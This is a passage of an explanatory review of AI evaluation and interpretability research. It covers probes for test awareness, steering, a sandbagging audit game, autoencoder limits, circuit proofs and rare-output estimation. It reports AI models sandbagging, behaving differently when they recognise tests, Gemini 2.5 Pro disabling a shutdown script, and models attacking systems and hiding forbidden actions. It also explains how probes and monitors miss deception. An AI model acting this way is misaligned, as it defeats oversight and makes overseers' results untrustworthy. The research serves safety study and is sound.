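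This gap shows that something in the activations separates the two groups of prompts and that the model's answers made little use of it. It doesn't show that the model knows it is in a test and won't admit it. Only 60 per cent of its answers were usable, so it may have struggled with the instructions. The two measures also differ, because an AUROC depends only on how the prompts are ranked, while a correct label also depends on the model's cutoff between the two groups. A model that answered "evaluation" every time would be right half the time, even if it gave that word a higher probability for every test than for every real request. An AUROC calculated from those probabilities would give a fairer comparison. Gemma 2 2B had no such gap, with an AUROC of 0.756 and 77 per cent of the prompts labelled correctly.

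Critics object that this "something" may be the style of the prompts. The tests in Manek's set are artificial multiple-choice questions, and the other prompts come from real users. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, showed that a simple classifier could separate the two from word counts alone, with an AUROC of 0.993. Noël then rebuilt Manek's directions with the labels shuffled, so that they carried no information about testing. On four Qwen models, the shuffled directions' scores were between 70 and 116 per cent as far from chance (0.5) as the published scores. On the largest model, a shuffled direction typically scored higher than Manek's AUROC of 0.69. The comparison didn't include Llama 3.2 1B, whose score was much further above chance.

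Results also depend on the wording that researchers use to find a direction. Noël wrote six ways of presenting a task as a test and six ways of presenting it as real use, and tried all 36 combinations on the same models. Larger models seemed more aware of tests with 21 of the combinations and less aware with the other 15. Two published studies had disagreed on this point, and Noël could reproduce either result by choosing the wording.

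Devbunova tested the objection by varying the format of prompts separately from their purpose. She had a language model rewrite ordinary chatbot requests as benchmark questions, for example with four answer options. A probe trained in the usual way on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct classed 94.5 per cent of the rewritten requests as tests. It also missed every test prompt written in a conversational style.

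Her next experiment supports the other side. She trained a new probe on examples in which format no longer revealed the purpose, and it classed only 7.2 per cent of the rewritten requests as tests while catching all the conversational ones. The activations therefore contain information about more than a benchmark's layout. However, she checked the new probe on prompts from the same collections as its training prompts, so it may have learned the style of each collection.

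Heidari and colleagues found their direction by contrasting prompts such as "You are talking to an AI evaluator" and "You are talking to a real user". When they pushed the activations towards the evaluator side, models wrote more about being in a test, which a direction that tracked only multiple-choice layout would be unlikely to cause. But for individual prompts, the probe's score barely predicted whether a model would mention a test, and for most of the models it predicted this no better than a random direction did.

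A model can be aware that it is being tested without plotting anything. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that steering an open-weight OpenAI model with features for sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, raised its awareness of tests about as much as steering it with features for scheming did. Some of this awareness may come from a general effort to work out what the other person expects.

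If a model behaves better whenever a prompt looks like a benchmark, its scores will mislead people who rely on them, whether it believes it is being tested or only responds to the prompt's style. The distinction matters more to researchers who try to stop the model from recognising tests, because they may remove its response to layout but leave its other ways of recognising a test intact.

### Whether recognition changes behaviour

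A developer with access to the activations can estimate b, the rate of misbehaviour when a model doesn't think it is in a test. The developer finds a direction in the activations that separates tests from use, removes it or pushes against it while the model runs, and repeats the test. If misbehaviour increases by more than it does with a random direction, some of the earlier good behaviour probably depended on the model recognising the test. If nothing changes, recognition may not have mattered, or the developer may have chosen the wrong direction. Tim Hua and colleagues tried this on a model they had trained to behave differently in tests. As Devbunova describes, they found a direction whose removal suppressed the trained behaviour.

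Anthropic has applied such methods to its commercial models. Li and colleagues report that the share of cases in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 voiced awareness of being tested rose from 20 to 80 per cent over its training in 2025. They add that Anthropic changed safety-relevant behaviour in that model, and in Claude Opus 4.7 in 2026, by steering along directions linked to awareness or removing them. So a and b seem to differ in these models. *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, by Yalvaçer, says that Anthropic looked for unvoiced awareness in Claude Mythos Preview and studied the effect of suppressing it. *Overview*, a summary of the same system card, says that in about 29 per cent of the transcripts from Anthropic's behavioural audit, the model privately considered whether it was being tested.

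Evaluators can't use steering without access to the model's weights. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 mentioned being tested in 42.6 per cent of cases and scored only 12.7 per cent on a measure of self-preservation bias. The model may have scored low because it generally behaves well or only because it thought it was being tested, and the researchers couldn't tell which without steering.

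OpenAI used a cruder check that doesn't require changing the activations. In its simulated coding sessions, a monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 73 times for Sol and 34 times for Astra, or 53 per cent fewer. When OpenAI left out every task on which either model had voiced awareness of being tested, the reduction was about 57 per cent. So voiced awareness doesn't explain why Astra did better, though Astra could still have recognised tests without saying so.

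Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult cybersecurity exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. All the targets were simulated, and Astra often considered in its reasoning that they might be. If it attacked only because it had correctly concluded that they were simulated, then a is higher than b and the test overstates the danger. But other companies' models had wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before some real break-ins during testing in 2026. A model that often makes this mistake has a high f, so its reckless behaviour in tests carries over into the real world.

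### A contest over sandbagging

The same problem affects tests of ability. If a model scores lower when it recognises a test, testers will underestimate what it can do in use. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game that the UK AI Security Institute and its partners ran to find out whether auditors could detect this kind of underperformance.

One team prepared five versions of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model. Two of them sandbagged, meaning that they performed below their ability in certain tests. The other three performed as well as they could, but the team could give any of the five odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse a second team of auditors, who had to work out which models were sandbagging. The auditors spent up to 160 person-hours on transcripts, prompts and probes, and then up to 80 more with permission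 to train the models.

| Approach | Result |
|---|---|
| Black-box: reading transcripts and varying prompts | Missed a sandbagging model and made honest ones look suspicious |
| Internal: probes for deception | Pointed to a sandbagging model on many tasks, but odd habits caused false alarms |
| Training on correct answers to the test | Restored the full ability of both sandbagging models, but sometimes improved honest ones too |

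Before the auditors could train the models, they classified only one of the five correctly and accused all three honest ones. With training, they got two right. Coin flips would have got 2.5 right on average. Black-box methods had mostly worked in an earlier practice round, where the first team made little effort to deceive the auditors.

Training was much better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. A single correct example from the test restored a sandbagging model's full performance, but examples from other tasks didn't. Removing the sandbagging may be enough for someone who only wants to know how dangerous a model could be, because the score after training reflects the model's ability whether or not the model had been hiding it. An auditor who needs to know whether a developer or a model is being deceptive still has to detect the sandbagging.

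Five models and one team of auditors are too few to estimate how often any method succeeds. The first team also trained the models directly to underperform, so they could do it without reasoning about it in writing. A model that came to underperform through its own reasoning might reveal this in its chain of thought, or its underperformance might be harder to train away than it was in these models.

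### Comparing predictions with use

Developers could test the assumption directly by predicting how a model will behave and checking the prediction after release. OpenAI can do this for coding. It reports that models reason about how someone will grade or monitor them roughly as often in its simulated sessions as in real ones. If the rates of serious misbehaviour also matched over several releases, results from simulated coding sessions would deserve trust for coding work. The comparison would miss any misbehaviour that monitors can't detect in either setting.

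Researchers could run a blind trial for hidden misbehaviour, like the one for hidden capabilities, in which some of the models have been trained to misbehave only when they don't recognise a test. Suppressing test recognition in all the models would show how often the method exposes misbehaviour that a model hides in tests, and how often it damages a well-behaved model and makes it misbehave.

To settle the dispute over probes, researchers need test prompts and real requests that match in format and come from collections the probe has never seen. Noël also recommends reporting what a direction with no relevant information would score. To compare models reliably, researchers would have to average over at least nine or ten wordings, even on favourable assumptions, but most studies have used one. If probes passed these checks and models still behaved well after researchers removed the directions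 the probes had found, a high rate of test recognition would be a much weaker reason to discount good results. If misbehaviour rose after the removal, testers would have to treat the original results as showing how the model behaves when it recognises a test.

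## Whether readings of a network are accurate and complete enough

Developers learn something by removing the direction that marks a test only if they have found the right direction and the network holds no second copy of the same information. Other readings of a network must likewise be accurate, meaning that the parts they describe exist and do what researchers think they do, and complete, meaning that they leave out nothing that matters to the question. Some questions require a far less complete reading than others. Transluce's researchers repaired the mistake about 9.11 while knowing almost nothing about the rest of the network, but nobody who knew so little could show that a model is hiding nothing.

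### What an autoencoder misses

Researchers can test a sparse autoencoder (SAE) by replacing the activation vector x at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction x̂ and letting the remaining layers run as usual. If the SAE's features captured everything the later layers use, the model would predict text as well as before.

The usual measure of prediction is the loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Many papers report how much of the loss the autoencoder "recovers", compared with the damage from setting the whole residual stream to zero at that layer:

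loss recovered = 1 − (L_SAE − L_model) / (L_zero − L_model)

Suppose the loss is 2 for the intact model, 3 with the autoencoder in place and 13 with zeros instead. The loss recovered is then 91 per cent, even though the probability that the model typically gives the correct token has dropped from 13.5 to 5 per cent. The score is high only because the model performs so badly with zeros, which is the baseline for the comparison.

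Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, preferred to judge an autoencoder by how much computing power it would take to train an ordinary model to the same loss as the model with the autoencoder inserted. The best result he knew of came from OpenAI's 16-million-feature autoencoder for GPT-4. With it inserted, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. Bushnaq guessed that most autoencoders did worse, some of them ten times worse. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for SAEs* (2025) still cited the GPT-4 figure. That figure covers one autoencoder at one layer, but following a computation through the network requires several, and their errors may add up.

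Loss falls slowly as computing power grows, so a small rise in loss can undo a lot of training. In an early test on the smallest GPT-2, an autoencoder raised the loss from about 3.3 to a little under 3.6. That is roughly the gap between two models in another family, one with seven times as many weights as the other. The same autoencoder can therefore be accurately described as "over 90 per cent recovered" and "as good as a much smaller model". The second description is more useful to a safety tester, because testers often worry about the abilities that a large model has and a smaller one lacks.

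Making the autoencoder bigger helps less and less. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* measured how much of the variation in the activations was missing from the rebuilt versions at layer 20 of Google's Gemma 9B. For an autoencoder with W features, the missing share roughly followed

0.186 + 2.708 × W^(−0.317),

which gives these values:

| Number of features | Variation missing |
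|---|---|
| 16,000 | 31% |
| 1 million | 22% |
| 16 million | 20% |
| No limit | 18.6% |

Some of the error comes from concepts for which the autoencoder has no feature, and a larger autoencoder would add those features. The last 18.6 per cent would remain at any size if the trend continued. A similar curve for autoencoders on GPT-4 levels off at 9 per cent, however much computing power goes into training them. These limits are extrapolations for particular designs, so a different kind of decomposition might not have them. But Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which spent much of 2024 on the problem, sees "no signs" of the error going away.

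The size of the missing share can be misleading. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026), a log of experiments on small models, found that reconstruction scores could be higher for larger language models even though the autoencoder did more damage to those models' predictions. The score, R², is one minus the error divided by the total variation in the activations. If the error grows from 10 to 20 while the variation grows from 50 to 200, R² rises from 0.8 to 0.9. The paper recommends judging autoencoders mainly by how they affect the model's behaviour, and warns against reading its results as a hard limit on interpretability.

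Even a perfect reconstruction would prove little by itself because, as Bushnaq points out, the network's original activations reconstruct themselves perfectly without explaining anything. Leo Gao, who worked on OpenAI's autoencoders, agreed with him about measuring the damage in computing power, and proposed that researchers should also be able to state necessary and sufficient conditions for each feature to be active. Neel Nanda also accepted that the damage was real and easy to overlook, but guessed that autoencoders could be useful anyway, and wanted to judge them by what people could do with them.

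Nanda's answer is reasonable for an investigator with a narrow question, since an autoencoder that is bad at French poetry may still help explain how a model does sums. It is less reassuring for an open-ended search. Most tokens in ordinary text are easy to predict, so removing many of a network's rarer mechanisms could leave its average loss almost unchanged. If the autoencoder missed a dangerous mechanism of this kind, neither its features nor the average loss would be likely to reveal the omission.

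### Features that split and features that go quiet

An autoencoder can also misrepresent the part of the activation it does capture. When researchers train one with more features, it may replace a single feature for dogs with separate ones for spaniels, terriers and guide dogs. Researchers call this feature splitting, and they have no principled way to decide which set of features is right.

A related problem, feature absorption, arises because training penalises the total activity of the features. Suppose a model represents "animal" and "dog" as two directions at right angles, and a passage about a dog contains one unit of each. An autoencoder with one feature for each direction incurs a penalty of 2λ. If its "dog" feature instead points halfway between the two directions, that feature alone can rebuild the same vector with a strength of √2, for a penalty of about 1.4λ. Training favours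 the lower penalty, so the "animal" feature stops responding to dogs, though it still responds to horses and cats.

A researcher who looked at the texts that activate this feature would label it "animal" and be right nearly every time. The label would fail only for animals common enough to have their own feature. If the general feature were for deception and the specific one for forging invoices, a monitor that tracked the deception feature would miss a forged invoice. Barez and colleagues list splitting and absorption among the known failure modes of autoencoders. They also list instability, meaning that retraining an autoencoder from a different random starting point can produce different features.

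Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that splitting counts against the method only if a network has one true set of parts. Biologists study ecosystems, organs, cells and molecules without asking which is the real level, and choose whichever helps with their problem. Williams and colleagues would judge a way of dividing up a network by how well it supports prediction and intervention.

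How finely features should be split seems to depend on the researcher's purpose. Someone who wants to stop a model talking about dogs needs the coarse feature, and someone who wants to know why it confuses two breeds needs the fine ones. Absorption, where a specific feature takes over some of a general feature's cases, is a problem for any purpose. If a dog feature absorbs those cases from an animal feature, the prediction that the animal feature is active when the text is about an animal is false for dogs.

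Williams and colleagues also raise the older philosophical problem of what makes an internal state represent cats rather than, say, cat-shaped things. Deception is a difficult case for safety testers. The same direction in a network's internal state may be active when the model reads a novel about a swindler, discusses lying in the abstract and misleads a user. If researchers' examples don't separate these cases, the researchers can't tell which one the direction represents.

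### Where simpler methods did better

In 2025, Google DeepMind's team found that simple probes on a model's raw activations detected harmful intent in users' requests better than probes that read interpretable features found by an autoencoder. One likely reason is that the autoencoder discards information that a probe on the raw activations can use. The team had expected the feature probes to work better on unfamiliar inputs, because a probe that reads only a few interpretable features should depend less on accidents of its training examples. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Smith and colleagues write that this prediction seems to have been largely false. The team got similarly poor results when it used autoencoders to remove knowledge from a model.

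Autoencoders also failed to beat a simpler method when Anthropic's researchers tried to stop Claude Sonnet 4.5 from recognizing that it was being tested. The direction that worked best came from a single pair of contrasting prompts.

Features proved more useful when researchers didn't know what to look for. Oscar Obeso and Javier Ferrando, two researchers supervised by the DeepMind team, were using autoencoders to study why models make things up. They found features that seemed to be active when the model could recall facts about a person or thing, and others that were active when it couldn't. By changing these features, they could make a model invent an answer when it would otherwise have said "I don't know", or say "I don't know" to an easy question. Nobody had thought to build a probe for this distinction because nobody knew that a model might represent it.

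Nanda, Smith and colleagues concluded that autoencoders are good at discovery, but that a researcher who already has a target in mind should collect examples of it and train a simple model on them. If researchers use an autoencoder's features only to suggest hypotheses, which they then test on the original model, the features can be less accurate, because a wrong one wastes only a little time. Missing features are a bigger problem, because researchers never form the hypotheses those features would have suggested.

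### What circuit tracing covers

Attempts to explain a whole computation have also produced real findings with large gaps. In the study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, circuit tracing gave a satisfying account of about a quarter of the prompts. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues chose those prompts themselves, so the figure is weak evidence of how much of ordinary use the method would explain. Many of their examples were also short and had one clear answer.

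Even a satisfying graph leaves out whatever the transcoder missed, the links that researchers pruned, and the reasons for the attention patterns. It also includes only features that were active, which is a serious limitation for safety work. If a model helps with a harmful request because something kept its refusal features from activating, those features won't be in the graph, and the researcher has to know to look for them.

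Each graph explains the choice of one token. An AI agent that writes 10,000 tokens while fixing a program makes 10,000 such choices, each depending on the earlier ones and on whatever its tools returned. Nanda, Smith and colleagues say that most existing methods work poorly on this kind of behaviour, where many of today's safety problems arise.

Intervention can also miss what a component does, because other components may compensate when it is switched off. Suppose an attention head adds 3 to the score of the right answer. When researchers switch it off, a later head that was doing little before may add 2. They measure a drop of only 1 and conclude that the first head hardly mattered. Finding little or no effect is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that a component is unimportant, much as a system's failure on a test is weaker evidence than it seems that the system lacks the capability.

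### What a good explanation has to do

Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, count someone as understanding how a network reaches its decisions if that person can use knowledge of the mechanism to predict the network's behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal, such as controlling it more precisely. A method that makes a model more polite meets the second condition, even though it doesn't come close to letting anyone predict the model's behaviour on arbitrary inputs.

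One way to read a network has three steps: breaking it into parts, describing what each part does, and testing the descriptions. If the descriptions fail the tests, either they or the division into parts may be wrong. The field still has no common standard for these tests, and Barez and colleagues argue that it needs one.

One claim about Claude 3.5 Haiku is that it links Dallas to Austin through an intermediate step, Texas. The parts of this mechanism are groups of features that researchers assembled by hand. The claim describes what activates these features and how they affect later ones, and the attribution graph provided evidence for both.

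Replacing "Texas" with "California" changed the answer to "Sacramento", so the state features are sufficient to determine the capital, at least when the rest of the prompt is unchanged. It is less clear whether they are necessary, because the model might have reached "Austin" from "Dallas" by the more direct route without them. The tests therefore give good support to the claim that the model used "Texas", but not to the claim that it used only "Texas".

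Predicting what a model will do on arbitrary inputs is much harder. The explanation suggests that the model will work out the state for other cities too, but we can't tell from it for which cities the model has simply memorised the capital. In the J-lens experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5, replacing an unstated step gave the matching answer 70 per cent of the time. This is strong evidence that the effect is real, but the effect isn't consistent enough to reliably predict the model's answer to the next question.

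The explanation of the small network that did arithmetic with circles easily passes the same test, because it covers every pair of numbers. Researchers have a few complete explanations like this, so they know what one looks like, but they disagree about whether to keep trying for one in large models.

### The ambitious programme

In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues described neural networks as made of interpretable features, connected by algorithms that people could learn to follow. The hope of explaining a whole network grew out of that work, and Gao's sparse transformers at OpenAI belong to the same tradition.

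The best argument for a full inventory of a network's parts is that some questions can't be answered without one. A probe covers only the property it was trained to find. If a future model contained a dangerous mechanism of a kind nobody had imagined, a collection of useful probes might miss it entirely, while a full inventory would at least include it.

Disappointing results so far are also weak evidence about a young science. One critic of Nanda, Smith and colleagues argued that people who make the most important breakthroughs can rarely say in advance how their work will be useful. The critic's examples were Newton and Darwin, who could hardly have predicted how mechanics and evolution would change the world, especially before they had the theories. In the critic's view, they would have done worse if they had considered only plans that would produce results within ten years. The critic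 took the new programme as a sign that people had given up on solving the problem and settled for making small gains on it.

Some recent work is encouraging. Gao and colleagues found complete circuits for simple tasks in their sparse models, and Cammarata argues that ordinary neurons are much easier to read than researchers had thought.

The argument from great discoveries leaves out the curious people whose work led nowhere. And even if only a complete account could prove an absence, that doesn't mean anyone will get one in time. Gao's models need at least a hundred times the usual computing power. Nanda once shared the ambition of a complete account, but Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with him for the podcast *80,000 Hours*, said that by September 2025 Nanda thought the most ambitious vision was "probably dead". *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds* quotes him as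 seeing no realistic world where people understand enough of the mess to give robust guarantees.

### The pragmatic programme

Nanda's team announced its alternative that December. The team starts with a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI, then picks a task on today's models that gives objective feedback on that problem. It tries the simplest methods first, whether or not they involve the network's internals.

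The main evidence is the team's own experience with autoencoders. For months the team had improved the trade-off between reconstruction error and the number of active features, but it couldn't say how useful the improvement was. Perfect reconstruction would have been wonderful, but it was unclear what anyone could do with an error of 15 per cent that they couldn't do with 20. Nanda, Smith and colleagues say they learned far more once they tried using the autoencoders for specific tasks, including tasks at which the autoencoders failed.

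They also argue that partial understanding is often enough, and that researchers can check it by making predictions. For example, Constantin Venhoff and Iván Arcuschin compared a model trained to reason with the base model it came from. The two differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back over its work. When the base model had to continue from "Wait", it was quite good at finding its own mistakes. Venhoff and Arcuschin guessed that the training had mostly taught the model when to backtrack. To test this, they had the base model write and used the reasoning model only to signal when to backtrack. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance, even though they were far from a full account of either network.

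Sometimes the simplest way to investigate a model's behavior is without examining its internals. Researchers investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro, while solving mathematics problems in a computer terminal, sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused because it couldn't both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied.

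This investigation worked because the model's written reasoning was informative, but such reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide. Lindsey gives this as one reason Anthropic changed its priorities in 2026. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who watch only the text will miss more. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what led to this. A team that can help them now has a strong reason to do so rather than spend the year on a decomposition that may be ready in ten years. Lindsey still lists basic research on how models think and generalise among Anthropic's current work.

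*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that the programme makes methods based on internals compete with methods that take fewer resources and need no access to internals. On this argument, the methods that survive will be the ones that score well, whether or not they produce any understanding, and the score will gradually replace the original goal. Nanda, Smith and colleagues see this danger too. They give the example of a lie detector that catches only models that write something like "I should lie now", which would do very well on a carelessly designed benchmark but fail against a model that lied strategically.

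The criticism is fair for tasks that reward only control, such as making a model refuse more often. It applies less to tasks that require finding something out, such as discovering a goal that another team has hidden in a model. The pragmatic programme includes both kinds, and whether the critics turn out to be right will probably depend on which kind gets more attention.

### Deception and the missing sign

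Both programmes aim to catch a model that is deceiving people, and incomplete readings do the most harm in that task. Nanda argued in 2025 that interpretability alone will not reliably find deception. Investigators who search a network and find no sign of deception haven't shown that it is absent, because it may be in the part they can't read or take a form they didn't look for. In the Gemma figures, the unread part is about a fifth of the variation at one layer.

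A search that finds no sign of deception is still evidence, and Bayes' rule applies to it as it did to failed tests of capability. Suppose an investigator starts at even odds, and behavioural tests miss a deceptive model 30 per cent of the time but never flag an honest one. A clean result then lowers the probability of deception to 23 per cent. If the investigator adds a probe that also misses 30 per cent, and the two methods fail independently, both will miss a deceptive model 9 per cent of the time, so a second clean result lowers the probability to about 8 per cent. If the two methods always fail on the same models, the probe adds nothing and the probability stays at 23 per cent.

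An imperfect reading can be valuable if it fails in different cases from the tests. It may do so, because a model that passes a behavioural test because it recognises the test may show that recognition in its activations. But both methods may also miss the same cases. Researchers usually train probes on examples of deception that they could recognise from behaviour, and a deception subtle enough to pass the tests may be unlike anything in the probe's training data. In this example, the true figure lies between 8 and 23 per cent, and investigators can narrow that range only by trying both methods on models that they know to be deceptive.

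### What would change people's minds

Nanda, Smith and colleagues say they can't rule out that the ambitious programme would succeed with time and investment, and that they would welcome a complicated method that verifiably worked. They want to judge such a method by its results on tasks rather than by reconstruction error. A decomposition would therefore be very persuasive if it found a planted problem that probes, prompting and reading the chain of thought had all missed, and even more so if researchers could also use it to predict a large model's behaviour on prompts someone else had chosen.

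In 2024, Bushnaq said he would be surprised if any autoencoder preserved even half of a serious model's effective computing power. If a description preserved most of that power across all the layers at once, and its labels were accurate enough to meet Gao's requirement, a nearly complete reading would look like an engineering problem.

Supporters of the ambitious programme should become less confident if the floors in the error curves persist through several new designs, or if readable models still need a hundred times as much compute as ordinary ones. They should also reconsider if partial methods keep catching planted problems in blind trials, including kinds that the investigators hadn't been told to expect. That success would suggest that people can often do without proof that a problem is absent, though it wouldn't refute the claim that only a complete account can provide such proof.

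Part of the disagreement is about how much time researchers have. Nanda, Smith and colleagues want their work to be useful within about ten years, and give special weight to the possibility that AI will match people in every area within two to five. They admit that some of their case for urgency won't persuade readers who are confident there is much more time, but they think frequent feedback would speed up the research either way.

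## Whether looking inside has changed a judgement about a model

Understanding only part of how a network works is still useful if it changes what someone concludes about the model. To show that it did, we need to know what the evaluator would have concluded from behaviour alone and whether a method that needs fewer resources would have led to the same correction, but few studies report both.

An early case shows that such conclusions can be taken too far. Barez and colleagues recall that in 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert worked out which functions the simple networks of the time could represent. For example, a network with no hidden layer can't tell whether exactly one of its two inputs is on. Testing trained networks could never have proved this, because it is a claim about every possible setting of the weights. The results contributed to a temporary decline in neural-network research,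 although a network with one hidden layer does the same task easily.

### Facts a model doesn't state

A model may fail to state a fact because its weights don't contain it, or because no prompt has brought it out. Zorik Gekhman and colleagues tried to distinguish these cases in *Inside-Out* (2025). For each question, they paired every correct answer with every incorrect one and defined the model's knowledge as the share of pairs in which the correct answer ranks higher. This share is the AUROC from the research on test recognition, calculated within a single question.

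The score depends on how the answers are ranked. Gekhman and colleagues ranked them externally by the probability the model gave each one, or by asking the model whether the answer was true. They ranked them internally with a probe trained on right and wrong answers to other questions. In three small open-weight models, the internal scores were on average 40 per cent higher than the external ones, though the gap varied a lot between models. For some questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 tries. By the 3/n rule, the model's chance of producing it was probably below 0.3 per cent.

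A tester who had only those 1,000 answers would have concluded that the model lacked the fact, so looking inside does seem to change the judgement here. But the probe had the advantage of learning from labelled examples, which the outside methods didn't. A fairer comparison would be with the same model fine-tuned on those examples to judge answers. The result also shows only that the model can recognise the correct answer once somebody supplies it, which is little use to a person who doesn't know it. Recognition would matter more with something like a list of candidate chemical recipes, where an attacker who held the weights could use a probe to choose among them.

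Researchers later found easier ways to reach some of this knowledge. In *Thinking to Recall* (2026), Gekhman and colleagues report that letting a model reason in writing before it answers a simple factual question can bring out answers that are otherwise practically unreachable. Bartosz Cywiński and colleagues, in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), trained models to use a fact while denying that they knew it, then compared ways of extracting it. The most successful approach in most of their tests was to write the first few words of the model's reply and let the model continue, which requires no access to activations.

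### Skills that form before scores rise

If a skill forms inside a network before it affects test scores, developers could get a warning during training. The small network that adds numbers by placing them on circles is the clearest example. It memorised its training examples early but kept failing on pairs it had not seen for thousands of passes through the data. When it began to get them right, the improvement looked sudden.

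Nanda, Chan and colleagues knew the network's eventual method, so they could measure how much of it had formed earlier in training. They calculated the loss with only the five circles left in place, and again with only the five circles removed. Between about pass 1,400 and pass 9,400, the ordinary scores on both old and new pairs barely changed. Over the same period, the network got better at the task with only the circles, and worse at its training examples without them. The general method was therefore forming long before the memorised answers faded and it became visible in the ordinary scores.

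Nobody could have used these measures to warn of the change in advance, because Nanda and colleagues had to analyse the finished network to learn which circles to look for, and another training run would produce different ones. They also had no general way to predict when the change would come.

Two later studies applied the idea to language models. Angelica Chen and colleagues, in *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), followed the training of BERT, an early Google model. Some of its attention heads abruptly began to link grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object, and the model's scores on grammar tests rose only afterwards. When the researchers suppressed this attention pattern during training, the grammatical skills didn't develop properly, so the pattern contributed to them. Ziyue Li, Chenrui Fan and Tianyi Zhou (2025) studied a mixture-of-experts model with seven billion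 weights. They tracked which experts processed each training text and found that the routes for different texts became more alike as the model's benchmark scores improved, even after training loss had levelled off. Their measures take very little computation, but they track general progress and wouldn't reveal that a model was learning to write malware.

A developer can often get an early warning without studying any mechanism. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many skills seem to appear suddenly only because the scoring is all or nothing. If an answer has ten tokens and the model gets each one right with probability 0.5, the whole answer is right about once in a thousand tries. At 0.9 per token, it is right 35 per cent of the time. A developer who tracks the token probabilities therefore sees steady progress where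 the scores show a jump. Charlie Snell and colleagues (2024) found that a model fine-tuned on a task shows the skill earlier than one that is only prompted. From small fine-tuned models, they could sometimes predict whether a skill would appear in models trained with up to four times as much computing power. For large models, nobody has yet shown that internal measures give a warning these methods would miss.

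### From a circuit to a proof

Testing a model on a sample of inputs always leaves some doubt about the others, which a proof could remove. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues used their understanding of a circuit to write a proof about its performance. Their main network was a transformer with a single attention head, which took four numbers from 0 to 63 and had to output the largest. The head attends mostly to the largest number and copies it to the output.

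The proof bounds the damage that everything else can do. Take some invented figures and ignore a few smaller terms. Suppose the head's relevance score for the largest number is at least 5 higher than its scores for the other three. The largest number then receives at least

e⁵ / (e⁵ + 3) = 98 per cent

of the attention. If full attention to it would put the right answer at least 10 points ahead of any wrong one, and full attention to another number would put it at most 20 points behind, the right answer still wins by at least 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 20 = 9.4 points. This holds for every sequence that meets the conditions, so nobody has to run them. If the gap in relevance scores were only 0.5, the guaranteed share of attention would drop to 35 per cent and the worst case would be a loss of 9 points. The network may well get those sequences right, but this proof can't count them.

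There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible sequences. Trying them all on a computer proves the exact accuracy, but the proof is very long. A proof that goes through combinations of three numbers instead has only 262,144 cases, and its guarantee was close to the true accuracy. Even shorter proofs gave much weaker guarantees. Across 102 ways of constructing a proof and 151 trained networks, Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs needed more understanding of the mechanism, and that a more faithful account of the mechanism gave a stronger guarantee.

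The weak bounds come mainly from leftover weights that have no pattern anyone can describe. A proof has to assume that these all push towards the wrong answer at once. If there are 100 leftover terms of up to 0.1 each, the worst case is a total of 10, while random terms of that size would typically add up to about 1. In a deep network, these worst cases would build up from layer to layer.

None of this changed anyone's opinion of the network, because trying every sequence had already shown how accurate it was. The method would be needed where trying every sequence is impossible, as with twenty numbers instead of four, which give about 10³⁶ sequences. But the proofs concern average accuracy over random sequences, which a few thousand random tests could estimate closely. The proofs add certainty and a list of the inputs they cover.

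Researchers have since written such proofs for somewhat harder tasks, but not for language models. Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi and colleagues (2024) examined networks trained to combine two rearrangements of five objects. Their explanation led to proofs that ran three times as fast as trying every input and guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of the networks. Explanations from earlier papers had seemed convincing but gave no useful guarantee. Trying to write a proof therefore changed the judgement of those explanations, rather than of the networks.

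### Outputs too rare to sample

Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton asked whether a model's activations could be used to estimate how likely it is to do something that testers have never seen it do. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), they took small transformers with one, two or four layers and chose output tokens that appeared between once in 100,000 and once in a billion random inputs. Each estimation method was limited to 65,536 runs of the model, so ordinary sampling would usually never produce the chosen token. To check the estimates, they ran the models on more than four billion inputs.

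One kind of method extrapolates from the activations. Suppose the rare token's score averages 5 points below the winning token's, and the gap varies from input to input in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The rare token should then win about once in 3.5 million inputs. We would have to sample about ten million inputs to have a good chance of seeing it win even once, but a few thousand are enough to estimate the curve. Wu and Hilton's more elaborate version splits each final activation vector into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs. This turns 65,536 real activations into about four billion artificial ones.

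In the other kind, importance sampling, testers search for inputs that produce the rare output and then correct for drawing those inputs too often. If they draw a certain sort of input 1,000 times more often than it naturally occurs, they count each rare output it produces as a thousandth of one. The versions Wu and Hilton used calculate from the model's weights which changes to an input would make the rare output more likely.

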